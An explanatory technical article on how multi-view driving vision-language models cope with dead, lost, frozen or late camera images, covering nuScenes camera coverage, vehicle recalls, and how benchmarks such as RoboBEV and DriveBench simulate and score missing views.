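# Missing camera views and dropped frames in multi-view driving vision-language models

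## Surround cameras, driving language models and the ways a view is lost

A multi-view driving vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes in images from several cameras around a vehicle, together with a text question or instruction, and answers in text. Developers use such models to describe traffic and to explain or suggest manoeuvres. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs a path or control commands for the ego vehicle, the vehicle that carries the cameras. Both depend on a surround view, a set of images taken at the same moment that together cover every direction. The cameras, and the cables and computers behind them, occasionally fail, and an image then arrives black, out of date or not at all. The model may still have to answer a question about a stretch of road for which it has no usable image.

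### Six cameras and the seams between them

Much of the research on this problem uses nuScenes, a public dataset that the company nuTonomy recorded in Boston and Singapore with two small electric cars. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). Six cameras point to the front, front left, front right, back, back left and back right, and each takes 12 images a second at 1600 × 900 pixels. The cars also carried five radars and a lidar (a spinning laser scanner), but data from these sensors helps a VLM only if its designers feed it in.

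The front and side cameras each cover 70° and point 55° apart, so neighbouring views share about 15°. The rear camera is wider, at 110°, and shares about 20° with the view on either side of it. *VGD*, a method for rebuilding street scenes in 3D from these images, comes with a lower estimate: *VGD* (2025) puts the overlap at approximately 10%, where the nominal angles would suggest about a fifth of a 70° view. Even on the more generous figure, at least half of every view has no second camera to back it up. Take away the back-left camera. The front-left view still reaches to 90°, directly beside the car, and the back view picks up again at 125°. Between them lies a wedge of 35° with no image at all. Loss of the front camera opens a wedge of 40°, and loss of the rear camera one of 70°. (This arithmetic treats the six cameras as if they sat at a single point.)

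This layout is still in use. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces the KITScenes dataset, which also has six surround cameras covering 360°, but at a much higher resolution and with extra forward-facing cameras.

Before changing lanes, a human driver checks the mirror and looks over the shoulder; a driving model gets these views from its side and rear cameras. For *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) wanted driving clips in which the front camera is not enough, so they gave a large VLM only the front video of each clip and asked it whether that was enough to understand the driving situation. This filter was meant to select lane changes, where another vehicle may be in the blind spot beside and behind; merges, where the room available depends on how traffic moves in the adjacent lane; and intersections, where vehicles approach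 from the side. Some clips may need the other cameras less than the VLM judged, though people checked the resulting questions and removed faulty ones. The examples also show that losing a view harms only the answers that depend on it, so a VLM whose back-left camera has failed can still report the colour of a traffic light ahead as well as before.

### From six images to one answer

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents the camera input as an array of *N* × *H* × *W* × 3 numbers. *N* is the number of cameras, typically six to eight, *H* and *W* are the height and width of each image in pixels, and the 3 is for each pixel's red, green and blue values.

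A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, processes this array first. The transformer cuts each image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch's appearance and position. An image scaled to 448 × 448 pixels and cut into 14-pixel squares gives 1,024 patches, so six cameras give more than 6,000, which many models then reduce. A bridge network converts the vectors into visual tokens, which have the format the language model uses for words and can appear alongside text tokens in the model's input.

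The prompt contains the tokens of the front image, then those of the front-left image and so on, often with the camera's name before each image, and ends with the question. The language model processes all of this as one sequence, so it can in principle connect a bumper at the edge of one image with the rest of the same car in the next. It writes its answer one token at a time.

Camera names indicate which way each camera pointed, which the pixels do not show. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, a test of VLM reliability, on nuScenes images. It includes questions that refer to an object by a tag with its number, camera and position. The tag "c1, CAM_BACK, 0.6958, 0.6241" points to a car about 70% of the way across the back view and 62% of the way down. Other designs do not give the model separate images. Liu and colleagues tile the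 six views into one video with two rows of three, so position in the grid replaces the camera name. Some systems fuse the camera views into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings as if seen from above, before the language model receives any input.

The basic chain doesn't check whether an image is usable. The encoder turns a black image into as many tokens as any other, and these represent an even, dark surface. A night scene with the headlights off would produce similar tokens. If the software leaves the image out altogether, the sequence gets shorter, and where the prompt identifies cameras by order alone, every later image moves up one place. The model may then treat the back-right image as the back-left one. This is arguably worse than a black image, because the model assigns a clear view to the wrong side of the road.

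A VLA adds an action head to the same machinery. Hu and colleagues write the action at time *t* as *a*<sub>*t*</sub> = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where *x* is the input, *F* the VLM and *H* the head (no longer the image height). They distinguish heads by how they arrive at an action:

- A language head writes the action as text or as special action tokens.
- A regression head calculates numbers directly, such as a steering angle or a series of waypoints, the positions the vehicle should reach at set times.
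- A selection head scores a list of candidate paths and picks one.
- A generation head starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path.

In a dual system, the VLM only provides guidance, as text or internal vectors, and a separate planner uses it to produce a path within physical and safety limits.

The choice of head affects how a model can respond to a missing view. A VLM can generate text saying that it has no image of the left lane, while a regression head outputs only coordinates, whatever the input. Unless the designers add a separate uncertainty output, a path planned beside an area the cameras don't cover has the same form as one planned with all six cameras working. In a dual system, the VLM can warn the planner if the planner has a way to use the warning.

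### What arrives when a view fails

A camera can fail for many reasons, but the model has access only to the resulting input, so it is more useful to sort failures by that input than by their cause.

| Failure | What the model receives | What could give the failure away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead camera | A black image, or none, for as long as the fault lasts | The blackness, or one image too few |
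| Lost frame | A single gap or black image in an otherwise normal stream | Good images just before and after |
| Frozen frame | An old image, delivered again as if it were current | A scene that stands still while the vehicle moves; a repeated timestamp |
| Late frame | A real image that arrives after its moment has passed | A timestamp older than those of the other cameras |

The effect of a lost frame depends on how often the model gets images. nuScenes cameras record 12 images a second, so one lost frame stretches the interval between usable images from 83 to 167 milliseconds. The dataset's annotated keyframes are half a second apart, so a model that works only from keyframes and loses one has a gap of a full second, in which a car closing at 10 metres per second comes 10 metres nearer. A model that uses surround images from a single moment has no earlier image to fall back on, so a lost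 frame affects it in the same way as a dead camera.

Frozen frames are harder to catch because the image itself is sharp, well lit and shows a plausible street. A model with several past frames could compare them and find that one view has stopped changing while the other five have not, although this clue disappears when the vehicle waits at a red light. A model with only one set of surround images can do little more than check whether neighbouring views match. A van cut off at the edge of the front-left image should continue in the back-left image, but it may not if one of the two is frozen. A timestamp would show that the frame is old, and nuScenes stores when each exposure began. But the image array in the formula of Hu and colleagues has no place for capture times, so a timestamp helps the model only if someone puts it into the prompt or checks it beforehand.

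A late view keeps updating, unlike a frozen one, but it lags behind the others. In nuScenes, the lidar triggers each camera as its beam passes the centre of that camera's view. Because the lidar turns 20 times a second, even normally timed images in one set can be up to about 50 milliseconds apart, and a late frame exceeds this normal spread. The system can wait for the late frame, which delays the answer or the path, or it can go ahead with images of mixed age. If a frame is a quarter of a second late, a car closing at 10 metres per second appears 2.5 metres further away than it is.

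Rain and blur degrade a view without removing it. A smeared image of a wet road still contains headlights and the rough outline of a lorry, and a model can do better or worse at reading them. In DriveBench, Xie and colleagues apply 15 kinds of damage to images and group them by type. Weather covers fog, snow, rain, darkness and excess brightness, while external disturbances cover water splashes and obstacles on the lens. Motion blur and transmission errors have groups of their own. Sensor failures include Camera Crash and Frame Lost, which are both simulated with black images, and colour saturation. Frozen and late frames are not among the 15, so DriveBench results do not show how a model copes with either.

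A degraded view can be hard to tell from a missing one, as when mud covers almost the whole lens. A workable test is whether the pixels still depend on what is in front of the camera now. By this test, a frozen frame counts as missing even if it looks good, while a view through dense fog is just barely still a degraded one.

### Camera failures in production vehicles

Recall records show that these faults occur outside the laboratory. Ford recalled 1,076,138 vehicles whose central screen could freeze, turn black and restart, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V315* (2025), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). If that happened in reverse gear, the rear image could be "frozen, missing, or delayed", which covers most of the faults in the table above. The cause was a sequencing error in the wireless part of the infotainment software. NHTSA had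 passed 37 owner complaints to Ford, 15 of which described a frozen image while reversing. Ford knew of one minor crash and no injuries. By May 2026 the US total had risen to 1,085,154, according to Ford's dealer notice *NEW VEHICLE DEMONSTRATION / DELIVERY HOLD* (2026).

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025), a reverse current at start-up could short-circuit the computer board in some Teslas and leave the rear camera display blank. The recall covered 239,382 vehicles. Tesla expected about 2% of them to have the defect and had counted 887 warranty claims.

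Both forms include a field for the warning the driver gets. Tesla wrote that the display appears blank in reverse, and Ford wrote "None". A driver who sees a blank screen knows to turn round and look. A frozen picture gives the driver no reason to, so Ford warns in its report of a "false representation" of where the vehicle is. Black and frozen images differ in much the same way for a model.

These recalls concern images shown to a person, and neither report describes a VLM failure. Ford's fault was in the infotainment software, downstream of the camera, so a driving model that gets its images by another route might never receive the frozen one. Faults can also occur at the camera itself. *Jaguar recalls over 93K Range Rovers due to water pooling* (Miller, 2026) reports an October 2026 recall over water that collects around the rearview camera.

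A driving system can fail to act on degraded images even when it has software written for that purpose. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, includes software meant to detect when visibility has become too poor. NHTSA examined nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) finds that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not recognise the conditions or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for further data in July 2026.

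### Notice, infer or fill in

Suppose the back-left camera has failed and its image is black, but the other five cameras work. Someone asks the model, "Is there a car behind us on the left, and can we move into the left lane?"

The model may answer that the back-left image is black and that it cannot determine whether the lane is free. A response that declines to answer because the images lack the necessary information is called an abstention.

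The model may instead infer something from the remaining views. For example, the back camera may show the front of a silver car, one lane over, at the right edge of its image. Because that camera faces backwards, the right edge of its image is on the ego vehicle's left, and the model concludes that a car is coming up on that side. This approach has some chance of success because the gap in coverage is short. For a lane 3.5 metres to the side, the 35° wedge without an image runs from level with the cameras to about 2.5 metres behind them, plus the distance between the front-left and rear cameras on the roof. That is about the length of a car or less, so a vehicle alongside will often extend into a neighbouring view, though a motorcycle may not. If the model has earlier frames, it can also use those, since a car that was overtaking a second ago is probably still nearby.

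The model may instead fabricate an answer, for example that the left lane is clear or that a white saloon is following at a safe distance, when no image it received shows either. A fabricated answer can happen to be true, since the lane beside a vehicle is often empty. It differs from an inference in that nothing in the input supports it, so a reader who has only the answer cannot tell the two apart.

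The most useful reply to this question would combine noticing and inferring. It would say that the back-left image is missing, that the back view shows a silver car in the left lane, and that the ego vehicle should therefore stay in its lane. A VLA has to respond through the vehicle's motion. It can hold its lane until the remaining cameras show that the way is free, or it can pull out to the left along a path that looks ordinary.

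## How tests take a view away

Researchers usually simulate a camera failure by removing images from recordings made with working cameras, then asking the model the same questions again. The reference answers still hold because the street itself hasn't changed. There are several ways to remove an image, and a model can react quite differently to each.

### Black, zeroed, absent or old

The simplest method sets every pixel to zero, which gives a black image. The resulting visual tokens are not empty, because encoders usually subtract an average brightness from each pixel first, which turns black into a strongly negative value.

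A tester can instead let the encoder run and then replace its output with zeros. These zeroed features give the language model no information about the image, not even that it is dark. No ordinary camera fault produces this input, so it serves mainly as a control.

Leaving an image out shortens the input. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a driving VLA this way. The model uses only a front camera, so without the image it has to plan from the ego vehicle's motion and three seconds of history. A separate run replaces the image with random noise of the same size, which removes the street without darkening the image. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) withholds three of the six nuScenes views from ten VLMs. It labels each remaining image with its camera's name,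 which keeps the models from assigning a view to the wrong side when the input is shorter, and lists the withheld cameras in the prompt.

To simulate a frozen frame, the tester repeats an old image. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) directly compared this with blackout, though for robot arms rather than cars. It gave two vision-language-action models either black images or repeated copies of the frame from the moment the fault began. With normal images, both models completed more than 90% of tasks. They completed 28.9% and 51.6% when the camera overlooking the scene went black, and both fell below 10% when it froze. Results from black images are therefore a poor guide to results from frozen ones. One plausible reason for the difference is that a black image contains nothing to act on, while a frozen one shows objects in places they have since left.

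### Camera Crash and Frame Lost in RoboBEV

DriveBench takes its two missing-view tests, Camera Crash and Frame Lost, from *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark by several of the same researchers. *RoboBEV* tests 3D detectors, which combine the six camera images into a bird's-eye view and mark cars, pedestrians and other objects with 3D boxes. It applies eight kinds of damage, each at three levels, to the nuScenes validation set.

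Camera Crash removes the images from a fixed set of cameras throughout a sequence. Frame Lost randomly decides at each moment, separately for each camera, whether to drop its image. The extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), gives the parameters. The last two columns below are calculated from them.

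| Level | Camera Crash: cameras removed | Frame Lost: chance that an image drops | Frame Lost: chance that all six drop at once | Frame Lost: average length of an outage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 2 | 2/6 | 0.1% | 1.5 frames |
| Moderate | 4 | 4/6 | 8.8% | 3 frames |
| Hard | 5 | 5/6 | 33.5% | 6 frames |

If each image drops independently with probability *p*, all six drop together with probability *p*<sup>6</sup>. A camera that drops out stays out for 1/(1 − *p*) frames on average. At each level, the two tests remove the same average number of images (two, four or five out of six), so they differ mainly in how the losses are spread over time.

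Even the easy level of Camera Crash removes two cameras, so RoboBEV never tests the loss of a single camera, presumably the most common case on the road. At the hard level of Frame Lost, the model receives no image at all a third of the time, which fits poorly with the stated aim of choosing levels that do not entirely destroy performance. A detector that carries information over from earlier frames may get through such a gap, but one that uses only current images has no input.

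The damaged dataset has 866,736 images. Dividing that by eight kinds of damage, three levels and six cameras gives 6,019 moments, which matches the number of half-second keyframes in the 150 validation scenes. The frames in Frame Lost are therefore half a second apart, and an outage of six frames lasts about three seconds.

RoboBEV summarises the results in a resilience rate:

RR = (*S*<sub>easy</sub> + *S*<sub>moderate</sub> + *S*<sub>hard</sub>) / (3 × *S*<sub>clean</sub>)

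Here *S* is the nuScenes Detection Score, a combined measure of how well the boxes match the real objects. A resilience rate for Camera Crash combines the loss of two, four and five cameras into one number, so it doesn't show how performance changes as more cameras are lost. *M²-Occ* (2026) reports separate results for a model that predicts which parts of the space around the vehicle are occupied. The overlap between predicted and actual occupied space was 31.18% with all six cameras, 27.70% with one missing, 20.00% with three missing and 13.57% with five missing. The model kept 89% of its original score with one camera missing and 44% with five missing.

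A black image is a reasonable test for a detector because the reference data still include the cars in the blacked-out view, and the detector loses points for missing them. VLM answers are harder to score because a model can always write a fluent sentence about the blacked-out view, and that sentence may match the reference by chance.

### What changed in DriveBench

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench from DriveLM, a large set of human-annotated questions about nuScenes scenes. They selected 200 keyframes and 1,261 questions in four tasks: 400 perception questions about the objects around the vehicle and how they are moving, 61 prediction questions about what those objects will do next, 600 questions asking for planning advice, and 200 behaviour questions about the ego vehicle's own steering and speed. They removed questions that depend heavily on earlier frames. They also rebalanced the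 answers, because "going straight" was so common in DriveLM that a model could score well by always choosing it.

The test covered twelve models: GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two specialised for driving. All date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations behind current models. The 17 conditions were clean images, the 15 kinds of damage, and a text-only condition in which the models received only fully black images.

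Xie and colleagues reused image-processing code from RoboBEV and other earlier work. Their supplement describes Camera Crash as black frames for particular cameras and Frame Lost as black frames chosen at random. Unlike RoboBEV, it doesn't give the number of cameras or the drop rate, so readers can't tell from the definitions whether a Camera Crash score reflects one black view or five.

The main tests also use images from a single moment, which removes most of the difference between the two conditions.

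According to the supplement, the system prompt describes the input as "up to six camera images", but when a question concerns only one camera, the model receives only that camera's image. If that image is black, the model has no other view to reason from.

In the earlier example, the back-left camera is dead and a silver car is at the edge of the back view. Under DriveBench's rule, a question about an object in the back-left view would come with a single black image, without the back view. The model could notice the problem or fabricate an answer, but it could not infer from the back view that a car was coming. For that question, Camera Crash is in effect the same test as the text-only condition.

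The consequence for the scores is simple to write down. Suppose a share *q* of the single-camera questions have a black image, chosen at random, and the rest have a clean one. The expected Camera Crash score on these questions is then

*S*<sub>crash</sub> = (1 − *q*) × *S*<sub>clean</sub> + *q* × *S*<sub>black</sub>

where *S*<sub>black</sub> is the score when the only image is black. Both terms on the right are things DriveBench already measures in its clean and text-only conditions, so the mixture adds nothing about reasoning from partial views. Only questions that involve several cameras can do that. The published counts divide the questions by task and format, not by the number of cameras, so the share of such questions is unclear. The perception multiple-choice questions, at least, each concern one marked object in one view.

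### A black image is not the same as no image

The supplement also contains a small experiment on DriveLM-Agent, a VLM fine-tuned on DriveLM. Xie and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions from the original, unbalanced dataset and removed all visual information in two ways.

| Task | Clean images | Zeroed pixels | Zeroed features | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 95.56% | 64.91% | 90.72% | 27.55% |
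| Behaviour | 58.82% | 28.16% | 35.91% | 23.40% |

On the perception questions, zeroing the pixels lowers the model's score by 31 points, but zeroing the features lowers it by only 5. Someone who tried only one method would conclude either that the model relies heavily on its images or that it barely needs them, depending on the method.

The second conclusion is closer to the truth for this dataset. "Going ahead" is the correct answer to most of the perception questions, and Xie and colleagues argue that the model memorised this answer during fine-tuning. When the visual features are zero, the model can default to it and usually be right. The tokens from a black image, however, represent an input unlike the daytime streets that dominate the training data, and they may push the model away from its default towards wrong answers. This effect is an inference from the scores, but it would explain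 how a model can do worse with a black image than with no visual information.

Some of a large drop under black images may come from the disturbance that a black input causes, so the drop does not prove that the model was using what the images showed. The gap between the two methods is smaller on the behaviour questions, at 8 points, and both methods leave the model much closer to guessing.

Both conditions remove every view, so the experiment does not measure the effect of losing one camera. A test that removed one view would have the same ambiguity. If accuracy falls when the back-left image is black, the model may have needed that image, or the tokens from the black image may have interfered with its use of the other five images. Running the same question with the image left out, or with its features zeroed, would help distinguish these explanations.

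### What a full test would vary

A full test would vary how the missing view is encoded, which cameras fail, how many fail, how long they fail, whether the prompt discloses the loss, and whether the question depends on the lost view. Existing tests each cover some of these factors.

The choice of camera matters because most driving questions depend on the front views. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) contains 122 questions about possible conflicts with other road users, each labelled with the camera that best supports its answer. Javadov and colleagues used 55 of them. Of the 52 with a supporting view, 48 rely on one of the three front cameras and two on the back-left camera. If a tester switched off the back-left camera for all these questions, a model could make no adjustment for the missing view and still look robust.

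Six cameras can fail in 63 combinations. RoboBEV's Camera Crash uses at most 36 of them, since it never removes exactly one, three or all six cameras. Testing every combination on 1,261 questions, with all the surviving views supplied, would take about 79,000 answers per model. That is less than four times as many as DriveBench's 17 conditions need, so computation is not much of an obstacle, at least for short answers.

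How long a fault lasts can matter only to a model that receives several frames or acts over time. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides software that inserts faults in bursts, or unbroken runs of faulty frames, and labels every frame with the type and severity of its fault. Bursts model a loose cable better than Frame Lost, in which losing one image doesn't make losing the next more likely. When a fault starts can also matter. In robot-arm experiments by Suh and colleagues, one model never succeeded when its wrist camera froze at the start of the task, but succeeded 69.3% of the time when the camera froze after the gripper had closed.

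Telling the model that a view is missing changes what the test measures. DriveBench's standard prompt does not mention that an image is black, so the model has to notice this itself, although a separate set of questions does name the damage. Javadov and colleagues always named the withheld cameras, so their models only had to take the missing views into account, which should be easier. Running the same questions with and without the notice could show whether a model fails to detect the loss or detects it and answers anyway.

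Whether the question depends on the lost view is probably the most important variable, and the one most obscured by averaging over all questions. Liu and colleagues tested this by rerunning their questions with only the front view. Wang and colleagues' labels, which mark the view that supports each answer, allow a more exact comparison. Javadov and colleagues split each question's six cameras into two sets of three, without regard to the labels, and compared the model's accuracy on the set containing the supporting view with its accuracy on the other set. The model loses three cameras either way, so the difference in accuracy reflects the missing evidence rather than the loss of images in itself.

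The same subtraction would work for a single camera if one run removed the supporting view and the other removed an irrelevant view. Wang and colleagues also kept five questions that cannot be answered from any of the six views. The correct camera choice for these is "none", so they provide a small check on whether a model reports that the evidence is absent even when every camera works.

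## How answer scores change when cameras go dark

Each of DriveBench's 200 keyframes comes with one multiple-choice question about whether a marked road user is going ahead, turning left or turning right. Only one option is correct, so scoring takes no judgement. The results below, which Xie and colleagues published in 2025, are percentages of correct answers.

| | Clean images | Camera Crash | Frame Lost | All images black |
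| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 93.3 | 80.0 | 40.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 39.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 32.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| InternVL2 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 34.5 |
| Oryx | 51.0 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 19.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
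| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 23.0 |

Qwen2-VL is an open model from Alibaba with 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions. Phi-3 is a small Microsoft model, and InternVL2, Oryx and the LLaVA models are also open. DriveLM-Agent is the only model in the table built specifically for driving.

The larger Qwen2-VL model loses half its accuracy under Frame Lost, while the smaller one loses three points. The smaller model also gets 56.5% with no usable image, so its accuracy drops less because it hardly used the images for these questions, not because it is more robust.

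People's scores fall much more than those of most of the models, although the human sample covered only 15 of the 200 keyframes. The percentages correspond to 14, 12 and 6 correct answers out of 15, so the drop under Camera Crash is two questions. A 95% interval around 12 out of 15 runs from about 55% to 93%, which overlaps heavily with the interval around 14 out of 15 (70% to 99%). Xie and colleagues also tried to avoid showing people the same keyframe under different kinds of damage, so some of the difference may come from easier or harder questions. The fall to 40% under Frame Lost is too large to be explained by chance alone. Like the models, the participants saw only one image when a question concerned one camera, so they could only guess when that image was black.

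The behaviour questions are less informative. They have four options, so random guessing gives 25%, and several models score no better than that with clean images, which leaves little room for their scores to fall when cameras fail. GPT-4o scores 25.5% with clean images, 26.5% under Camera Crash and 28.5% under Frame Lost. Qwen2-VL 72B scores 23.0%, 27.0% and 25.0% in the same conditions, and 36.5% when every image is black. Humans drop from 66.7% with clean images to 60.0% under Camera Crash and 40.0% under Frame Lost.

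DriveLM-Agent does best of the models on these questions, scoring 44.0% on clean images, 41.0% under Camera Crash, 39.5% under Frame Lost and 25.5% with all images black. But DriveBench takes its keyframes from DriveLM's training set, so DriveLM-Agent may have seen some of these scenes and their answers during fine-tuning.

These numbers should not be applied to current models. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B and NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-1.5-10B, on four sets of driving questions with degraded images. The effects on accuracy and on the reliability of the models' confidence varied with the model, the dataset and the number of views or frames supplied.

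### Estimating how many images were black

The scores allow a rough estimate of the number of black images, which DriveBench's definitions leave out. Solved for *q*, the share of questions with a black image, the mixture formula given earlier becomes

*q* = (*S*<sub>clean</sub> − *S*<sub>damaged</sub>) / (*S*<sub>clean</sub> − *S*<sub>black</sub>)

For Qwen2-VL 72B under Frame Lost, *q* = (60.0 − 29.5) / (60.0 − 23.5) = 0.84. Xie and colleagues do not report *q*, so the values below are calculated from their accuracies for the models where the formula gives a usable result.

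| | *q* under Camera Crash | *q* under Frame Lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Oryx | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| InternVL2 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 0.03 | 0.62 |

RoboBEV's drop rates for Frame Lost were 0.33, 0.67 and 0.83. The estimates from Qwen2-VL 72B and Phi-3 both fit the hardest level (0.83). With 200 questions, chance can move each by about 0.05 either way, so their agreement to two decimal places is partly luck. Oryx and DriveLM-Agent fit the middle level (0.67) better. The human result is compatible with the hardest level. If five in six images are black and people guess among three options for those, they should get about 43%, and they got 40%. On balance, the hardest level seems the most likely.

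If so, five out of six Frame Lost questions about a marked object came with no visual information. Qwen2-VL 72B's fall from 60.0% to 29.5% then mostly reflects having no image, and provides very little evidence about the effect of losing one frame from one camera.

Camera Crash is harder to interpret. For three models, *q* is just under 0.6, which matches none of RoboBEV's levels (two, four or five cameras out of six). An exact match isn't necessary, because marked objects are not spread evenly over the cameras. If five cameras were off and the sixth held 42% of the marked objects, *q* would be 0.58. The very low values for InternVL2 and DriveLM-Agent are a bigger problem, since the same images should have been black for every model. The formula assumes that the black images are a random sample, but Camera Crash removes fixed cameras, so a model that does unusually well or badly on questions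 about those cameras will give a misleading *q*.

Some models score lower on a mixture of clean and black images than on either all-clean or all-black images, although the mixture should produce a score somewhere in between. GPT-4o scores 59.0% on clean images and 59.5% on all-black ones, but only 50.0% under Camera Crash and 51.5% under Frame Lost. LLaVA-NeXT also falls below both its clean and all-black scores. Run-to-run variation seems unlikely to explain GPT-4o's drop under Camera Crash, which amounts to 18 questions out of 200. Perhaps the all-black test differed in some other way, such as the number of images sent with each question.

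### Why a stable score can be a bad sign

LLaVA-1.5 scores 50.0% on DriveBench's perception questions with clean images, in fog, with dead cameras and with all-black images. Xie and colleagues found that it always answers "going ahead", which is correct for half of the questions, so the images don't affect its score.

By comparison, a system that has to find objects in the images should do much worse when images are missing, and DETR3D does. It is one of the 3D detectors that Xie and colleagues tested in RoboBEV. Its mean average precision (a combined measure of how many objects it finds and how many of its detections are right) is 0.347 on clean images. Averaged over the three levels, which remove 61% of the images on average, it falls to 0.114 under Camera Crash (a 67% loss) and 0.090 under Frame Lost (a 74% loss).

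A fall in score can even reflect good behaviour, because exact-match scoring gives no credit for declining to answer. A careful model might get 60% of the questions right when it can see the object and say so when it can't. With five in six images black, its accuracy would be 10%. A model that always answers "going ahead" would get 50%, even though the careful model is far safer to ask about a blind spot.

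The sample answers from real models that Xie and colleagues published for Frame Lost and for all-black images include no abstentions. They quote one from a separate experiment, in which a model replied that "it is not possible to determine the moving status of the object", but the question in that experiment mentioned the damage. Accuracy tended to fall when questions mentioned the damage, as one would expect if more honest answers score zero.

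When every image is black, Phi-3 gets 17.5% and Oryx 19.0%, well below the 33% expected from random choice among three options. Either these models favour turns in this condition, or many of their replies don't pick any of the options. Such replies could be abstentions or garbled text, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. This evidence therefore doesn't establish that Phi-3 is cautious, or that its 31-point fall under Frame Lost is a failure of reasoning.

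The wording of the question also affects how stable a score looks. In an additional test of Qwen2-VL 7B, Xie and colleagues drew a red box around the object instead of giving its coordinates. Accuracy was 56.0% on clean images, 54.5% under Camera Crash, 48.5% under Frame Lost and 50.0% with all images black, where the model always chose "going ahead". With coordinates in the question, the same model scored 56.5% on black images. The extra 6.5 points come from the text but would look like robustness in a table of scores.

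### Free-text answers and the LLM judge

Most of DriveBench's questions call for a written answer, which can't be checked by matching an option. Xie and colleagues scored these answers with an LLM judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, which compared each one with a reference and gave it up to 100 points. The table shows the average scores of four models. "Objects" refers to the open perception questions about what is important in the scene.

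| Task | Model | Clean images | Camera Crash | Frame Lost | All images black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | GPT-4o | 28.9 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B | 15.3 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 32.6 |
| | Qwen2-VL 72B | 22.1 | 17.6 | 15.5 | 13.9 |
| | DriveLM-Agent | 11.3 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Prediction | GPT-4o | 51.3 | 46.6 | 46.0 | 49.1 |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B | 37.9 | 36.6 | 35.9 | 37.8 |
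| | Qwen2-VL 72B | 49.4 | 40.9 | 34.8 | 5.6 |
| | DriveLM-Agent | 44.3 | 46.3 | 33.6 | 4.7 |
| Planning | GPT-4o | 75.75 | 84.08 | 74.54 | 73.21 |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 41.7 |
| | Qwen2-VL 72B | 61.3 | 57.4 | 56.3 | 53.4 |
| | DriveLM-Agent | 68.7 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 65.2 |

Some of these results make no sense if the score measures how well a model describes the road. Qwen2-VL 7B more than doubles its score for listing important objects when none are visible. GPT-4o keeps 97% of its planning score with every image black, and it scores eight points higher on advice when cameras have crashed than when they all work. The planning score of Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA, rises as the images disappear, from 52.9 on clean images to 55.7 under Camera Crash, 57.8 under Frame Lost and 61.0 with all images black.

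GPT-4o's planning score of 84.08 is its highest in any of the 17 conditions, and the next highest is 77.56. The score is above both the clean and the all-black scores, so a simple mixture of the two cannot explain it. Chance is also unlikely, because there are 600 planning questions. GPT-4o may give more general, cautious advice when an image is black, and the judge may score such advice higher. Xie and colleagues don't publish any of the answers behind this score, so the cause is unknown.

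Prediction scores follow a different pattern. They fall close to zero for three models when all images are black: Qwen2-VL 72B, DriveLM-Agent and Phi-3.5, a later version of Phi-3 that drops from 45.1 to 4.9. Scores that low probably mean that many replies were empty, irrelevant or refusals. The losses under Frame Lost are much smaller. If that test used RoboBEV's hardest level, all six images went black together about a third of the time. If Qwen2-VL 72B then scored as usual whenever at least one image survived, and 5.6 otherwise, its average would be 34.7. Its actual score was 34.75. The same calculation gives 31.1 for DriveLM-Agent, which got 33.6. It is off by seven or eight points for Phi-3.5 and Oryx, in opposite directions, and there are only 61 prediction questions, so the close match for Qwen2-VL 72B may be a coincidence. Still, the calculation gives a reason not to treat the Frame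 Lost score as a measure of how models perform when only some images are missing.

### What the judge rewards

The judge follows a rubric, a list of criteria with a maximum number of points for each.

| Question type | Points available |
| --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | Correct option 50, object recognition 10, location and orientation 15, awareness of conditions such as weather or sensor limitations 15, clarity 10 |
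| Objects | Action 20, motion 20, fit with the driving context 15, situational awareness 15, conciseness and clarity 20, grammar 10 |
| Prediction | Objects in order of priority 20, description 20, state of the object 15, recommended action 15, logical flow 20, clarity and grammar 10 |
| Planning | Action 40, reasoning 20, stated probability 15, context and safety 15, conciseness and clarity 10 |

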